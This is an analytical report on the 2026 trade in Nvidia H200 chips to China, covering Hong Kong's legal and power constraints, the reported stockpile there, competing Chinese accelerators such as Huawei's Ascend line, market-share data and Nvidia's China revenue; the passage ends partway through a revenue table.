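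The border therefore let Beijing allow companies to buy the chips and put off deciding whether the chips could enter the mainland. If officials later let them in, the chips would be a short drive away.

Hong Kong already handled more than half of China's semiconductor imports, about $124 billion worth between January and May 2026, according to The Next Web. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $16.2 billion, or about three weeks of those imports.

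Engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen can use a chip in Hong Kong over a network link. This arrangement suits training, which sends little data across the border compared with the computation involved. A training text of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line would move in about 13 hours. The trained weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and would come back in about two minutes.

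The chips exchange data over NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second, about 700 times what the same line could carry. A company with 10,000 chips on the mainland and 90,000 in Hong Kong would therefore struggle to use them as one machine, and would have two clusters instead.

Distance is not a major obstacle to inference either, since a signal can travel from Beijing to Hong Kong and back in a few hundredths of a second. The difficulty is legal, because users' requests can contain personal information, and Chinese data law treats sending it to Hong Kong as sending it abroad.

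By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies already training their latest models in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times story in The Irish Times. A data-centre operator in Singapore called this "an obvious choice", and two people with direct knowledge said the practice had grown steadily since Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025.

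### How US export law treats Hong Kong

The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export control purposes. Until 2020 it treated Hong Kong as a separate destination with easier access to American technology. President Trump ended that with Executive Order 13936 in July 2020, and BIS changed its regulations to match later that year.

The chips could go to Hong Kong because Beijing treats it as outside the mainland for customs purposes, while US export rules treat it as part of China. BIS had agreed in January to review H200 applications for China case by case. A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia would also have kept the chips off the mainland, as Beijing wanted, but BIS reviewed applications for such sites with a presumption of denial. Both governments treat Macau the same way as Hong Kong, but it is much smaller, and the August reports name only Hong Kong.

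The American half of this arrangement looked uncertain for a few days in July 2026. The national emergency behind the executive order that had revoked Hong Kong's special trading status lapsed on 14 July, and China announced that the order would end. The US government then said the order remained in place, according to WDBO's *US lets Hong Kong emergency declaration lapse, lifting some sanctions*, an Associated Press story. In August, nine Democratic lawmakers wrote to Trump to ask which export-control provisions were still in operation (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

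US export controls continued to treat Hong Kong as part of China. In November, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) still described China as including Hong Kong for those controls. If Hong Kong had become a separate destination again, the H200 trade there would probably have become harder, because Chinese-owned sites there would have faced the same presumption of denial as those in Malaysia.

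A shipment to Hong Kong needed a licence with or without BIS's guidance of 31 May. That document, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), concerns Chinese-owned companies located outside China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Next Web was wrong to write that it closed "precisely the loophole a Hong Kong data centre would otherwise open".

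The Jerusalem Post, following the Financial Times, reports that the licences for mainland buyers also cover use in Hong Kong. This is plausible because the January rule does not distinguish between Hong Kong and the mainland. But a licence authorises the transaction that the exporter described, and the exporter has to describe the security of the place where the chips will go. An application that named only a site in Beijing might need amending before the buyer could install the chips in Hong Kong.

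Under the rule's text in the Federal Register, a licensed buyer must keep out unauthorised users. The buyer's own engineers would not normally count as unauthorised just because they log in remotely from the mainland, but an outside customer who rented the chips might.

### Could Hong Kong power them?

Tom's Hardware said in a headline that Hong Kong "can't power" the chips. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware's figure of about 581 megawatts for the territory's installed data-centre capacity, and notes that each chip draws 700 watts. On those two numbers alone the headline looks wrong, since even 600,000 chips would draw only 420 megawatts.

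The rest of the server also uses power. Nvidia lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for the DGX H200, its own eight-chip server. The chips account for 5.6 kilowatts of that, and ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans use most of the rest. The building also needs power for cooling and loses some in its electrical equipment. The figures in the table include an assumed extra 50% for cooling and these losses, which is fairly typical for a conventional data centre.

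| H200s | Eight-chip servers | Power for servers | With cooling and losses | Servers' share of 581 MW | Share of Hong Kong's average electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 13 MW | 19 MW | 2% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 128 MW | 191 MW | 22% | 4% |
| 600,000 | 75,000 | 765 MW | 1,148 MW | 132% | 22% |

The data-centre industry usually counts capacity as the power available to servers, so the fifth column leaves out cooling. The last column includes cooling and compares the total with Hong Kong's electricity consumption of roughly 45 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 5,100 megawatts.

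A batch of 10,000 chips would fit in Hong Kong without much trouble. One company's full allowance of 100,000 would take more than a fifth of the territory's 581 megawatts of data-centre capacity, which banks, telecoms companies and cloud services already use. If a tenth of that capacity were free, it could run about 45,000 H200s, shared among all the Chinese buyers.

The 600,000 chips that Reuters later reported in Hong Kong could not all run there at once. Even if every other customer moved out, the data centres could power only about 456,000 at maximum draw. Servers seldom draw their maximum, but at three-quarters of it the full stock would still need 574 megawatts, almost the entire capacity. Many older buildings would also struggle to supply enough power to each rack. Four of these servers in one rack draw about 41 kilowatts, while a conventional rack often has a supply of ten or less.

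Space in data centres is a more immediate limit than electricity generation. Hong Kong could find 191 megawatts more easily than a developer could find a site, connect it to the grid and put up a building, which normally takes years. The Jerusalem Post's summary mentions both too few suitable data centres and a power shortage that prevents quick expansion. According to TechRepublic, one of the Financial Times' sources said that everyone "struggles to find a way to use them in Hong Kong" and hoped that Beijing would gradually loosen its control.

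The headline is therefore right about the stockpile but not about a single batch. The shortage also helps explain how the Hong Kong condition could protect Chinese chipmakers. An H200 that runs in Hong Kong for a mainland company competes with a Huawei chip as much as one in Shenzhen does. If Hong Kong had had a few spare gigawatts, the condition would have moved the chips without helping Huawei much. Because it had so little spare capacity, the condition came close to a ban on using most of them. It is not known whether Beijing intended this, but officials almost certainly knew the territory's limits. On the mainland, by contrast, the government had drafted a $295 billion plan for AI data centres in June, according to The Next Web.

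### The stockpile

Three press reports give figures for the stock of H200s meant for China, but each omits information needed to compare the figures.

| Reported for | H200s | Location | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (Reuters) | 700,000 | not stated | Nvidia |
| August 2026 (Financial Times) | about 500,000 | not stated | Nvidia |
| Early November 2026 (Reuters) | about 600,000 | Hong Kong | not stated |

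Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters the November figure. They said the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne. The Hong Kong government did not respond to a request for comment.

The August and November figures probably describe many of the same chips. Few H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong by 14 July, according to Jeffrey Kessler's testimony, which FDD reported. If Hong Kong held 600,000 in early November, nearly all of them must have arrived in the next sixteen weeks, at about 37,000 a week. Nvidia's existing stock is the obvious source of so many chips so quickly. The extra 100,000 in the November figure could have come from the production that Jensen Huang said in March he was restarting, or the two newspapers' sources may have estimated differently.

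If the 500,000 chips in one place and the 600,000 in Hong Kong were all different chips, Nvidia would have had 1.1 million, well above the 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved up to May. This is possible, but it would require more to have happened than if the two groups overlapped. BIS issued more licences after May, and Nvidia could also have held chips it had no licence for yet.

Even the simpler reading is open to question until it is checked against US customs receipts. The chips should have passed through the United States and incurred the 25 per cent tariff on the way. On 600,000 chips declared at $27,000 each, the duty would be about $4 billion, which should be large enough to show in the receipts. If it does not, either the Reuters figure is too high, or some of the chips reached Hong Kong by another route or at a much lower declared value.

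The chips' owners are unknown. A US export licence names the parties to a sale, which suggests that most of the chips in Hong Kong were already intended for particular buyers. They could still have belonged to a distributor such as Lenovo, or to Nvidia until the buyer took delivery. Nvidia's revenue would be better evidence of ownership, because if Chinese companies had bought all 600,000 outright, Nvidia would have taken in about $16 billion, more than five times its entire revenue from China-based customers in the quarter to October 2025.

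Reuters described the 600,000 chips as stored, which is different from the use regulators had reportedly offered in August. Some H200s may have been running in Hong Kong by then, but the 600,000 figure is not a count of those. The stored chips were not part of the computing power available to Chinese developers. The stock was 12 to 20 times the 30,000 to 50,000 chips the mainland had probably received by then, and three times the upper limit reported in July.

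### Intermediaries and the price on the mainland

Some chips reached mainland China through intermediaries during the shortage there, while many others were being held in Hong Kong. Reuters' sources did not say how many came through intermediaries, and nothing in their account connects those chips to the Hong Kong stock.

Such a shipment could break US rules, Chinese rules or both. If a licensed buyer drove its own chips from Hong Kong to Shenzhen without import approval, it would break Chinese customs rules. If it sold them to another company, it would also need BIS's permission, because US rules cover a change of user within the same country. A smuggler who had bought the chips in a third country without a licence would have broken US rules before reaching the Chinese border.

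Buyers were willing to pay much more for Blackwell chips, which Washington did not license for China at all. A person told Reuters that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in October and that one with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million. That is over three times as much, though the Blackwell chips, if they were B200s, had only 2.3 times the H200's processing power by the US score. The greater risk and Blackwell's larger memory presumably explain some of the difference.

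These were asking prices. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the 6 million yuan quote did not confirm a sale. A procurement notice is better evidence of what a buyer agreed to pay. On 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an named a local company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, as the supplier of two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each.

| Price | Yuan per H200 |
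|---|---|
| Nvidia's reported price for Chinese buyers, at seven yuan to the dollar | about 190,000 |
| University procurement, October 2026 | 437,350 |
| Quote for an eight-chip server, divided by eight | more than 750,000 |

The university's price was 2.3 times what Nvidia reportedly charged. The server is even more expensive per chip, partly because it includes processors, memory, networking and fast links between its eight chips. The university ordered the PCIe version, a card that fits into an ordinary server and suits smaller jobs. Eight such cards would have cost about 3.5 million yuan, which leaves 2.5 million of the server's price for the rest of the machine. That seems a lot, so the price probably also included a premium for chips ready to train large models.

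The university is on the US Entity List, so the cards, if they arrived, are unlikely to have come under one of the H200 licences. The notice did not confirm delivery or state where the supplier had obtained them. Two cards are far too few to matter for China's computing power, but the notice is notable because a university known for aerospace and defence research could name an H200 supplier in a public document while Beijing was holding back most imports.

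In July, Nvidia cut more than half of its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers, according to The Next Web. That would leave intermediaries with fewer approved buyers to get chips from, which may have helped push up the price.

### What could happen to the stock

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but this did not settle what would happen to those already in Hong Kong. Reuters' report of 6 November is still the latest first-hand account of the chips there.

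A Chinese company that already owns its chips in Hong Kong does not need another delivery from Nvidia. US rules treat Hong Kong and the mainland as one country, so moving chips between them is not a controlled transfer if the user and the purpose stay the same. Beijing could therefore release the chips by approving their import, although a licence might tie them to a particular site.

It would be harder to find buyers for chips that still belonged to Nvidia or a distributor. On 16 November, the administration issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster explains that the rules also require licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. American companies would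 therefore be the easiest alternative customers. The sellers would not get back any duty they had already paid.

The same rules complicate running the chips in Hong Kong. They apply to data centres that provide Chinese companies with computing power above a total TPP of 12 million. It takes 758 H200s to exceed that threshold, and one batch of 10,000 would be about 13 times the threshold. Data centres that provided that much before the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A Hong Kong operator hosting chips for Tencent or ByteDance would have to find out whether the licence under which the chips arrived was enough.

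Demand for the stock may also weaken. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) reported on 2 December that Tencent was considering moving to Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware. Part of that budget was for rented computing, so Tencent might still take H200s if it could bring them into its own data centres.

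## The Chinese chips the H200 had to compete with in 2026

Three days after the Financial Times reported the first H200 deliveries, James wrote in Tom's Hardware that it was "already too late for Nvidia" because Chinese chips had cornered the market. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, had similarly argued that Beijing had switched to promoting chips from local rivals by the time Huang won permission to sell the H200. Huang called those rivals "giants".

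"Too late" could mean that Chinese companies no longer needed the H200, or that they still wanted it but their government had closed the market. Which is closer to the truth depends on how good the Chinese chips were, how many there were and what AI developers used them for.

### The makers and their chips

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese supplier. Its main AI accelerator in 2025 and early 2026 was the Ascend 910C, which combines two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. Two versions of the Ascend 950 followed in 2026, the 950PR for inference and the 950DT, which has faster memory and is mainly for training. On 17 September Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters that the 950PR was on sale in modest quantities and that customers were still testing systems built from the 950DT. He expected large-scale supply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a transcript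 in 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026).

Cambricon, a Beijing company, sells the Siyuan line of accelerators. Hygon makes ordinary server processors as well as accelerators. T-Head and Kunlunxin, the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu, began by supplying their parent companies and now also sell to others, including China's state telecoms operators. Four younger makers listed their shares within five weeks: Moore Threads and MetaX in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren and Iluvatar CoreX in Hong Kong in January 2026.

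Chinese makers publish less about their chips than Nvidia does. The table uses the most direct source for each chip.

| | Nvidia H200 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | T-Head PPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | 989 | 752 | not announced | not announced | not published |
| Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 1,504 (whole numbers only) | 1,000 | 1,000 | not published |
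| Memory | 141 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | not published |
| Links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 784 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | 700 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | not published | not announced | not announced | 400 W |

The 910C speed figures come from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a 2025 technical paper by Huawei engineers and the cloud company SiliconFlow. Huawei's roadmap gives a rounder figure of 800 teraFLOPS. Huawei announced the 950 figures in September 2025, before the chips went on sale. The T-Head figures come from a Chinese state television broadcast that same month.

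On these numbers the 910C has 76 per cent of the H200's 16-bit speed and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. The gap is wider for a developer who trains in 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did with its V3 model. Training at 8 bits needs floating-point numbers, which can represent very large and very small values, but the 910C's 8-bit circuits handle only whole numbers. The 910C would have to train at 16 bits, and the H200 at 8 bits is up to 2.6 times as fast as that.

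The 950 chips can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but at half the H200's speed. Their total processing performance is 8,000, compared with 12,032 for the 910C and 15,832 for the H200. Huawei's newer chips are slower than the 910C by this measure, but they improve on its memory, links and supported number formats.

For generating text, where memory bandwidth is the limit, the 950DT is about as good as Nvidia's H20. It reads the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in 17.5 milliseconds, compared with 14.6 for the H200, 22 for the 910C and 44 for the 950PR. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where arithmetic matters more, so it could save money on that chip's memory.

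### Making up for a slower chip

Huawei tries to offset Nvidia's lead in single chips by linking many more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of the 910C chips so that each can exchange data with any other at close to full speed. Nvidia's NVLink joins H200s only in groups of eight. To exchange data outside its group, each H200 in Nvidia's standard server uses a network connection of about 100 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, which is a ninth of its NVLink speed. The H200 can therefore lose much of its advantage in training jobs that need constant exchange between dozens of chips.

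SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the CloudMatrix 384 reached about 300 petaFLOPS at 16 bits. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips reached 180 petaFLOPS. Xu said in September 2026 that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 CloudMatrix 384 systems, which would contain at least 384,000 chips. He also argued that Nvidia's links slow from 1.8 terabytes per second inside a rack to 0.2 between racks, while Huawei's UnifiedBus links keep 0.8 between racks. He was promoting his own product and comparing it with a Blackwell system that China could not legally buy, but links between racks are also a weakness of the H200.

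Huawei's next systems are much larger. 芯智讯 reported that Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips in September. Its planned Ascend 960 system would support models of up to 10 trillion parameters, according to *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026).

SemiAnalysis estimates that one Huawei CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as the Blackwell rack and 2.3 times as much per unit of computing. Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts for 7.9 petaFLOPS, so Huawei's system needs about 45 per cent more power for the same amount of computing. The true difference is somewhat smaller, because the server's figure leaves out the network equipment between servers.

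China can pay for the extra electricity its own chips need more easily than it can obtain better chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than the H20 to produce the same number of tokens, and that some local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. With its bill halved, a data centre that used 50 per cent more electricity would pay a quarter less than one using H20s at full price, and the local government would cover the discount.

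### The cost of leaving CUDA

Developers usually write models in PyTorch, a free programming framework. PyTorch passes each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, to a kernel, a small program written for a particular chip. Nvidia has spent almost two decades building such kernels and the tools for writing more, under the name CUDA. Huawei's equivalent is CANN.

A simple model is easy to move if CANN has a fast kernel for every operation it uses. But leading laboratories write their own kernels to get more out of the hardware, and these do not run on another maker's chips. To switch chips, a team has to rewrite each kernel, check that small rounding differences do not disrupt training, replace the software that moves data between chips, and retune everything for the new chip's memory. A fault may appear only after weeks of training on thousands of chips, when it is expensive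 to find.

The Chinese chipmakers Moore Threads and MetaX design their software so that programs written for Nvidia's CUDA need few changes, while a third, Hygon, follows AMD's software. DeepSeek has published kernels in TileLang, a language that a compiler can translate for several makers' chips, so programmers do not have to rewrite their code for each.

Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, told reporters that software had been a bigger obstacle for Ascend than hardware. He said CUDA had been dominant two years earlier because academic researchers had grown up with it. He thought the new languages had since removed much of that advantage at leading laboratories, which now write large custom kernels for any chip they use. Liao has an obvious interest in saying this, but his argument fits how these laboratories work. It also implies that smaller companies, which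 rely on ready-made CUDA code, will find it hardest to switch.

### What developers trained and ran on Chinese chips

The developers' own technical reports are the best evidence of what Chinese chips can train.

| Model | Developer and release | Reported training hardware |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, July 2025 | Nvidia H800s |
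| Pangu Ultra | Huawei, April 2025 | 8,192 Ascend chips |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei, May 2025 | about 6,000 Ascend chips |
| Qianfan-VL | Baidu, September 2025 | more than 5,000 Kunlunxin P800s |
| GLM-Image | Zhipu, January 2026 | Ascend chips |

By early 2025, it was possible to train a large model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei had used them to train Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what 10,000 H200s can do in a month. Huawei reported using more than half of the Ascend chips' peak speed, a higher share than Meta achieved with Llama 3.1.

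But Huawei and Baidu were training on their own chips, with ready access to the engineers who designed them. An outside customer trained GLM-Image, but it is an image generator far smaller than a leading language model. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the two models in the table that did most for China's reputation abroad, were trained on Nvidia hardware.

DeepSeek's experience shows how hard it was for a company outside Huawei to switch from Nvidia to Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Ascend. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, according to people familiar with the matter. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. Neither company has published an account of what went wrong, so it is hard to tell how much was due to the chips,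 the connections between them or the software.

Ant Group, the payments company, had more success with a mixture of chips. Its technical report on the Ling models said that training on a trillion tokens cost about 6.35 million yuan with high-performance chips and about 5.08 million with lower-specification ones, 20 per cent less. Bloomberg reported that Ant had used chips from Alibaba and Huawei. The technical report also described jumps in the model's error during training, which the team had to learn to control.

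The evidence for inference is much stronger. In the CloudMatrix paper, each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second while running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size as V3. DeepSeek's figures for its service in early 2025 imply about 1,850 per H800. The tests were not identical, and an H200 should do better than an H800 because it reads memory 43 per cent faster. Even so, the 910C was clearly good enough to run a leading model for paying users.

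Zhipu adapted GLM-5, a language model it released in February 2026, to chips from seven Chinese makers, including Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon, according to its technical report on the model. DeepSeek was planning to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but it and other leading Chinese laboratories were still training largely on Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

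Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, cites a one-gigawatt data centre that Zhipu opened without any Nvidia chips. If accurate, that is a large commitment, but Fadilpasic could not identify the chips and did not say whether Zhipu would train new models there or only run existing ones.

### Shipments and market share

The most widely quoted market figures come from IDC, a research firm that counts the accelerators each maker ships in China. Reuters saw two of its reports in 2026. The 2025 figures below are from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and the 2026 figures are from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Numbers marked "about" are calculated from the shares and a total of roughly 2 million chips, inferred from the Nvidia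 and Huawei figures.

| Maker | Shipped in 2025 | Share | Shipped January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | not reported | | about 60,000 | 3% |

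The five Chinese makers in the table had 47 per cent of the market in the first half of 2026, and IDC tracked six others. Chinese chips had therefore probably passed half of the market, as *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July. In 2025 they had 41 per cent. Xu said in September that, by Huawei's own data, Ascend alone had overtaken Nvidia, but he admitted that figures for Nvidia's sales in China were hard to collect. Nvidia was still ahead in IDC's count in June.

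Nvidia's 34 per cent share is hard to explain. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in six months, although Huang had put the company's share at zero and H20 sales had almost stopped in 2025. Almost none of them can have been licensed H200s, since none had reached a buyer by mid-May. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products these were or whether they included advanced Blackwell chips. They may have been weaker cards that need no licence, older stock held by dealers, smuggled chips or a mix of these.

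That weakens the "too late" claim, which often rests on these market shares. Hardly anyone could buy the H200 in the first half of 2026, so it did not lose customers to Huawei in that period. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters story, also attributes part of the Chinese makers' earlier gains to Beijing's push for companies and government agencies to adopt domestic chips.

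Shipments in China's accelerator market totaled about 4 million in 2025 and 2 million in the first half of 2026, no faster than the previous year's average pace, even though Chinese AI companies were rationing access to their services. Chinese makers were mostly replacing sales Nvidia had lost. Huawei shipped a little over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, about 500,000 in the second half and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, so its growth slowed while demand was rising fastest.

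Chip counts also ignore differences in speed. If every accelerator Huawei shipped in those six months had been a 910C, their combined processing power would have matched that of about 435,000 H200s. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters later reported in Hong Kong had nearly 40 per cent more.

Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon would gain most as Nvidia retreated, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* relayed a prediction that Chinese makers would take nine-tenths of their home market. Both forecasts concern who will sell chips in China and leave open whether Chinese companies will have as many as they need.

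### Why Huawei could not make more

Xu told reporters who asked about selling abroad that Huawei didn't have enough capacity to meet even domestic demand. He expected the world's supply of AI hardware to catch up with demand around 2029, and mainland China's perhaps later. The Straits Times reported that Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce. The price increase suggests that Huawei had no trouble finding buyers.

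One limit is the manufacture of the processor itself. Huawei designs its chips but relies mainly on SMIC, a partly state-owned company in Shanghai, to make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest modern circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. SMIC uses an older kind of machine and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so SMIC produces fewer usable dies.

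The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield, the share of dies that work, had doubled in a year to close to 40 per cent on its newest AI chips. At that rate SMIC must make about five dies to get the two working ones that each 910C needs. The older process also makes the transistors larger and less efficient than those in the H200, which partly explains Huawei's higher power use.

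Some of Huawei's recent output used dies made by TSMC, Nvidia's own manufacturer, rather than by SMIC. CSIS reported in 2025 that companies acting for Huawei had obtained more than 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC before TSMC cut off the supply, enough for about a million 910Cs. Part of Huawei's growth in 2025 and 2026 may therefore have come from a stock that is running out.

The other limit is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Makers stack memory dies and place the stack beside the processor, so data can move over thousands of short connections at once. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the business. US rules have barred them from selling HBM to China since December 2024.

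Huawei had bought a large stock of memory beforehand, mainly from Samsung. The most promising Chinese supplier was CXMT, a memory maker in Hefei. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT might make about 2 million stacks in 2026. A 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for 250,000 chips a year, less than half the number IDC says Huawei shipped in six months. Huawei must have covered the rest from its stock, from other suppliers or with chips that use less memory.

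The 950 family is Huawei's first with memory the company designed itself, though The Straits Times notes that Huawei has said little about how the memory is produced. The use of in-house memory probably explains why the 950PR has only two-fifths of the 950DT's memory bandwidth, since less demanding memory is easier to make in quantity. This explanation also fits the order of release, as the 950PR, the inference version, went on sale months before the 950DT, the training version.

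Cambricon depends on SMIC too. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but that only about a fifth of the dies for its best models worked. Cambricon dismissed reports about its capacity as misleading. IDC's figure for Cambricon's market share in the first half suggests a pace of about 200,000 accelerators a year.

Chris McGuire, who supports export controls, estimated in 2025 that Huawei's total output of AI computing power would be about 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. IDC's count suggests that Huawei did better than many outsiders expected. McGuire's estimate also compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, most of which China could not have bought, so it is less useful to a Chinese buyer than the fact that Huawei was turning customers away.

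### Three million graphics cards

By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards at about $11,400 each, a total of over $35 billion. These figures come from two people familiar with the matter, cited in the Reuters story *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). All Chinese customers together had ordered more than 6 million cards.

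This card is built for professional computers, so it can generally avoid the US licence requirement only if its total processing performance is below 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. On that basis, 3 million of them would have at most the processing power of about 900,000 H200s. Nvidia's workstation cards also lack NVLink, which makes them a poor choice for training a large model. The buyers probably wanted them mostly for inference.

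Nvidia could make far fewer than the 6 million cards its Chinese partners had asked for. One source told Reuters that the company had said it could produce no more than 3 million in 2027 for the whole world. Another said the Chinese partners might get only 5 to 10 per cent of their request, or 300,000 to 600,000 cards. A later Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, implies about 60,000. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that the company blamed US export rules.

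Buyers who expect to receive a tenth of their order have a reason to ask for ten times what they need, so the $35 billion doesn't measure what the three companies would have spent. But even if only a tenth of the 6 million cards reflected real demand, those 600,000 would nearly equal the total number of accelerators IDC says Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of the year.

Beijing could also block the orders. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told the country's biggest technology companies not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, an earlier card that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). A year later officials were still deciding whether to allow the 5500. Companies were ordering a weaker Nvidia product without knowing whether either government would let them have it, even though domestic chips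 were supposed to have replaced Nvidia's in inference. This was most likely because Huawei had too few chips to sell and the companies' software already ran on CUDA.

### Was the H200 too late?

The case that China no longer needed the H200 is strongest for inference. The CloudMatrix results, the seven platforms that run GLM-5 and DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 Ascend chips all suggest that Chinese hardware can serve leading models well. A company that could get enough Chinese chips would have little reason to use scarce H200s for inference, and Beijing reportedly prohibited that use.

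For training, the evidence suggests that Chinese chips could not yet replace the H200. In November 2026 AsiaOne reported that the H200 still had capabilities no Chinese alternative matched, and leading laboratories were still training mostly on Nvidia hardware. Buyers had ordered more than 2 million H200s the previous winter and were later paying well above Nvidia's price on the unofficial market. Perhaps the best evidence is that Beijing blocked the chip, which would have been unnecessary if nobody wanted it. Officials also made companies explain why a Chinese chip would not do, which implies that they thought some companies could give a valid reason.

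Chinese companies wanted the H200 in 2026, but Beijing kept it out. James was right in the narrower sense that Nvidia had missed its chance to regain the dominance it had before 2022. Chinese companies had already adapted their models to chips from several domestic makers, and they had seen Washington cut off the H20 without warning. If Beijing had opened the border in August, they would have bought H200s for training but kept ordering from Huawei.

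The H200's advantage is also temporary. Xu expected much of China's model training to move to the 950DT during 2027. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its successor, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. That moves it from late 2027 to early 2027. Huawei's roadmap gives the 960 twice the 950's speed, or 2,000 teraFLOPS at 8 bits, which would make it the first Ascend chip to match the H200 on that measure. Peddie warned that some of the announced numbers still needed a data sheet, and Huawei would have to mass-produce the chip despite the same shortage of good dies and memory.

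## What the shipments earned Nvidia, February to October 2026

Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products in China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At $27,000 each, the price Reuters' sources gave in January, the 20,000 H200s reported for ByteDance and Tencent would account for only $540 million of that. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter had included no such sales.

The company's financial year 2027 began on 26 January 2026, so its first three quarters run almost exactly from February to October.

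### What Nvidia forecast and what it sold

With each quarter's results Nvidia publishes guidance, the revenue it tells investors to expect in the following quarter.

| Quarter to | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue | Licensed Hopper sales to China | Guidance for the next quarter | China data-centre computing in that guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $75.2 billion | none | $91.0 billion | none |
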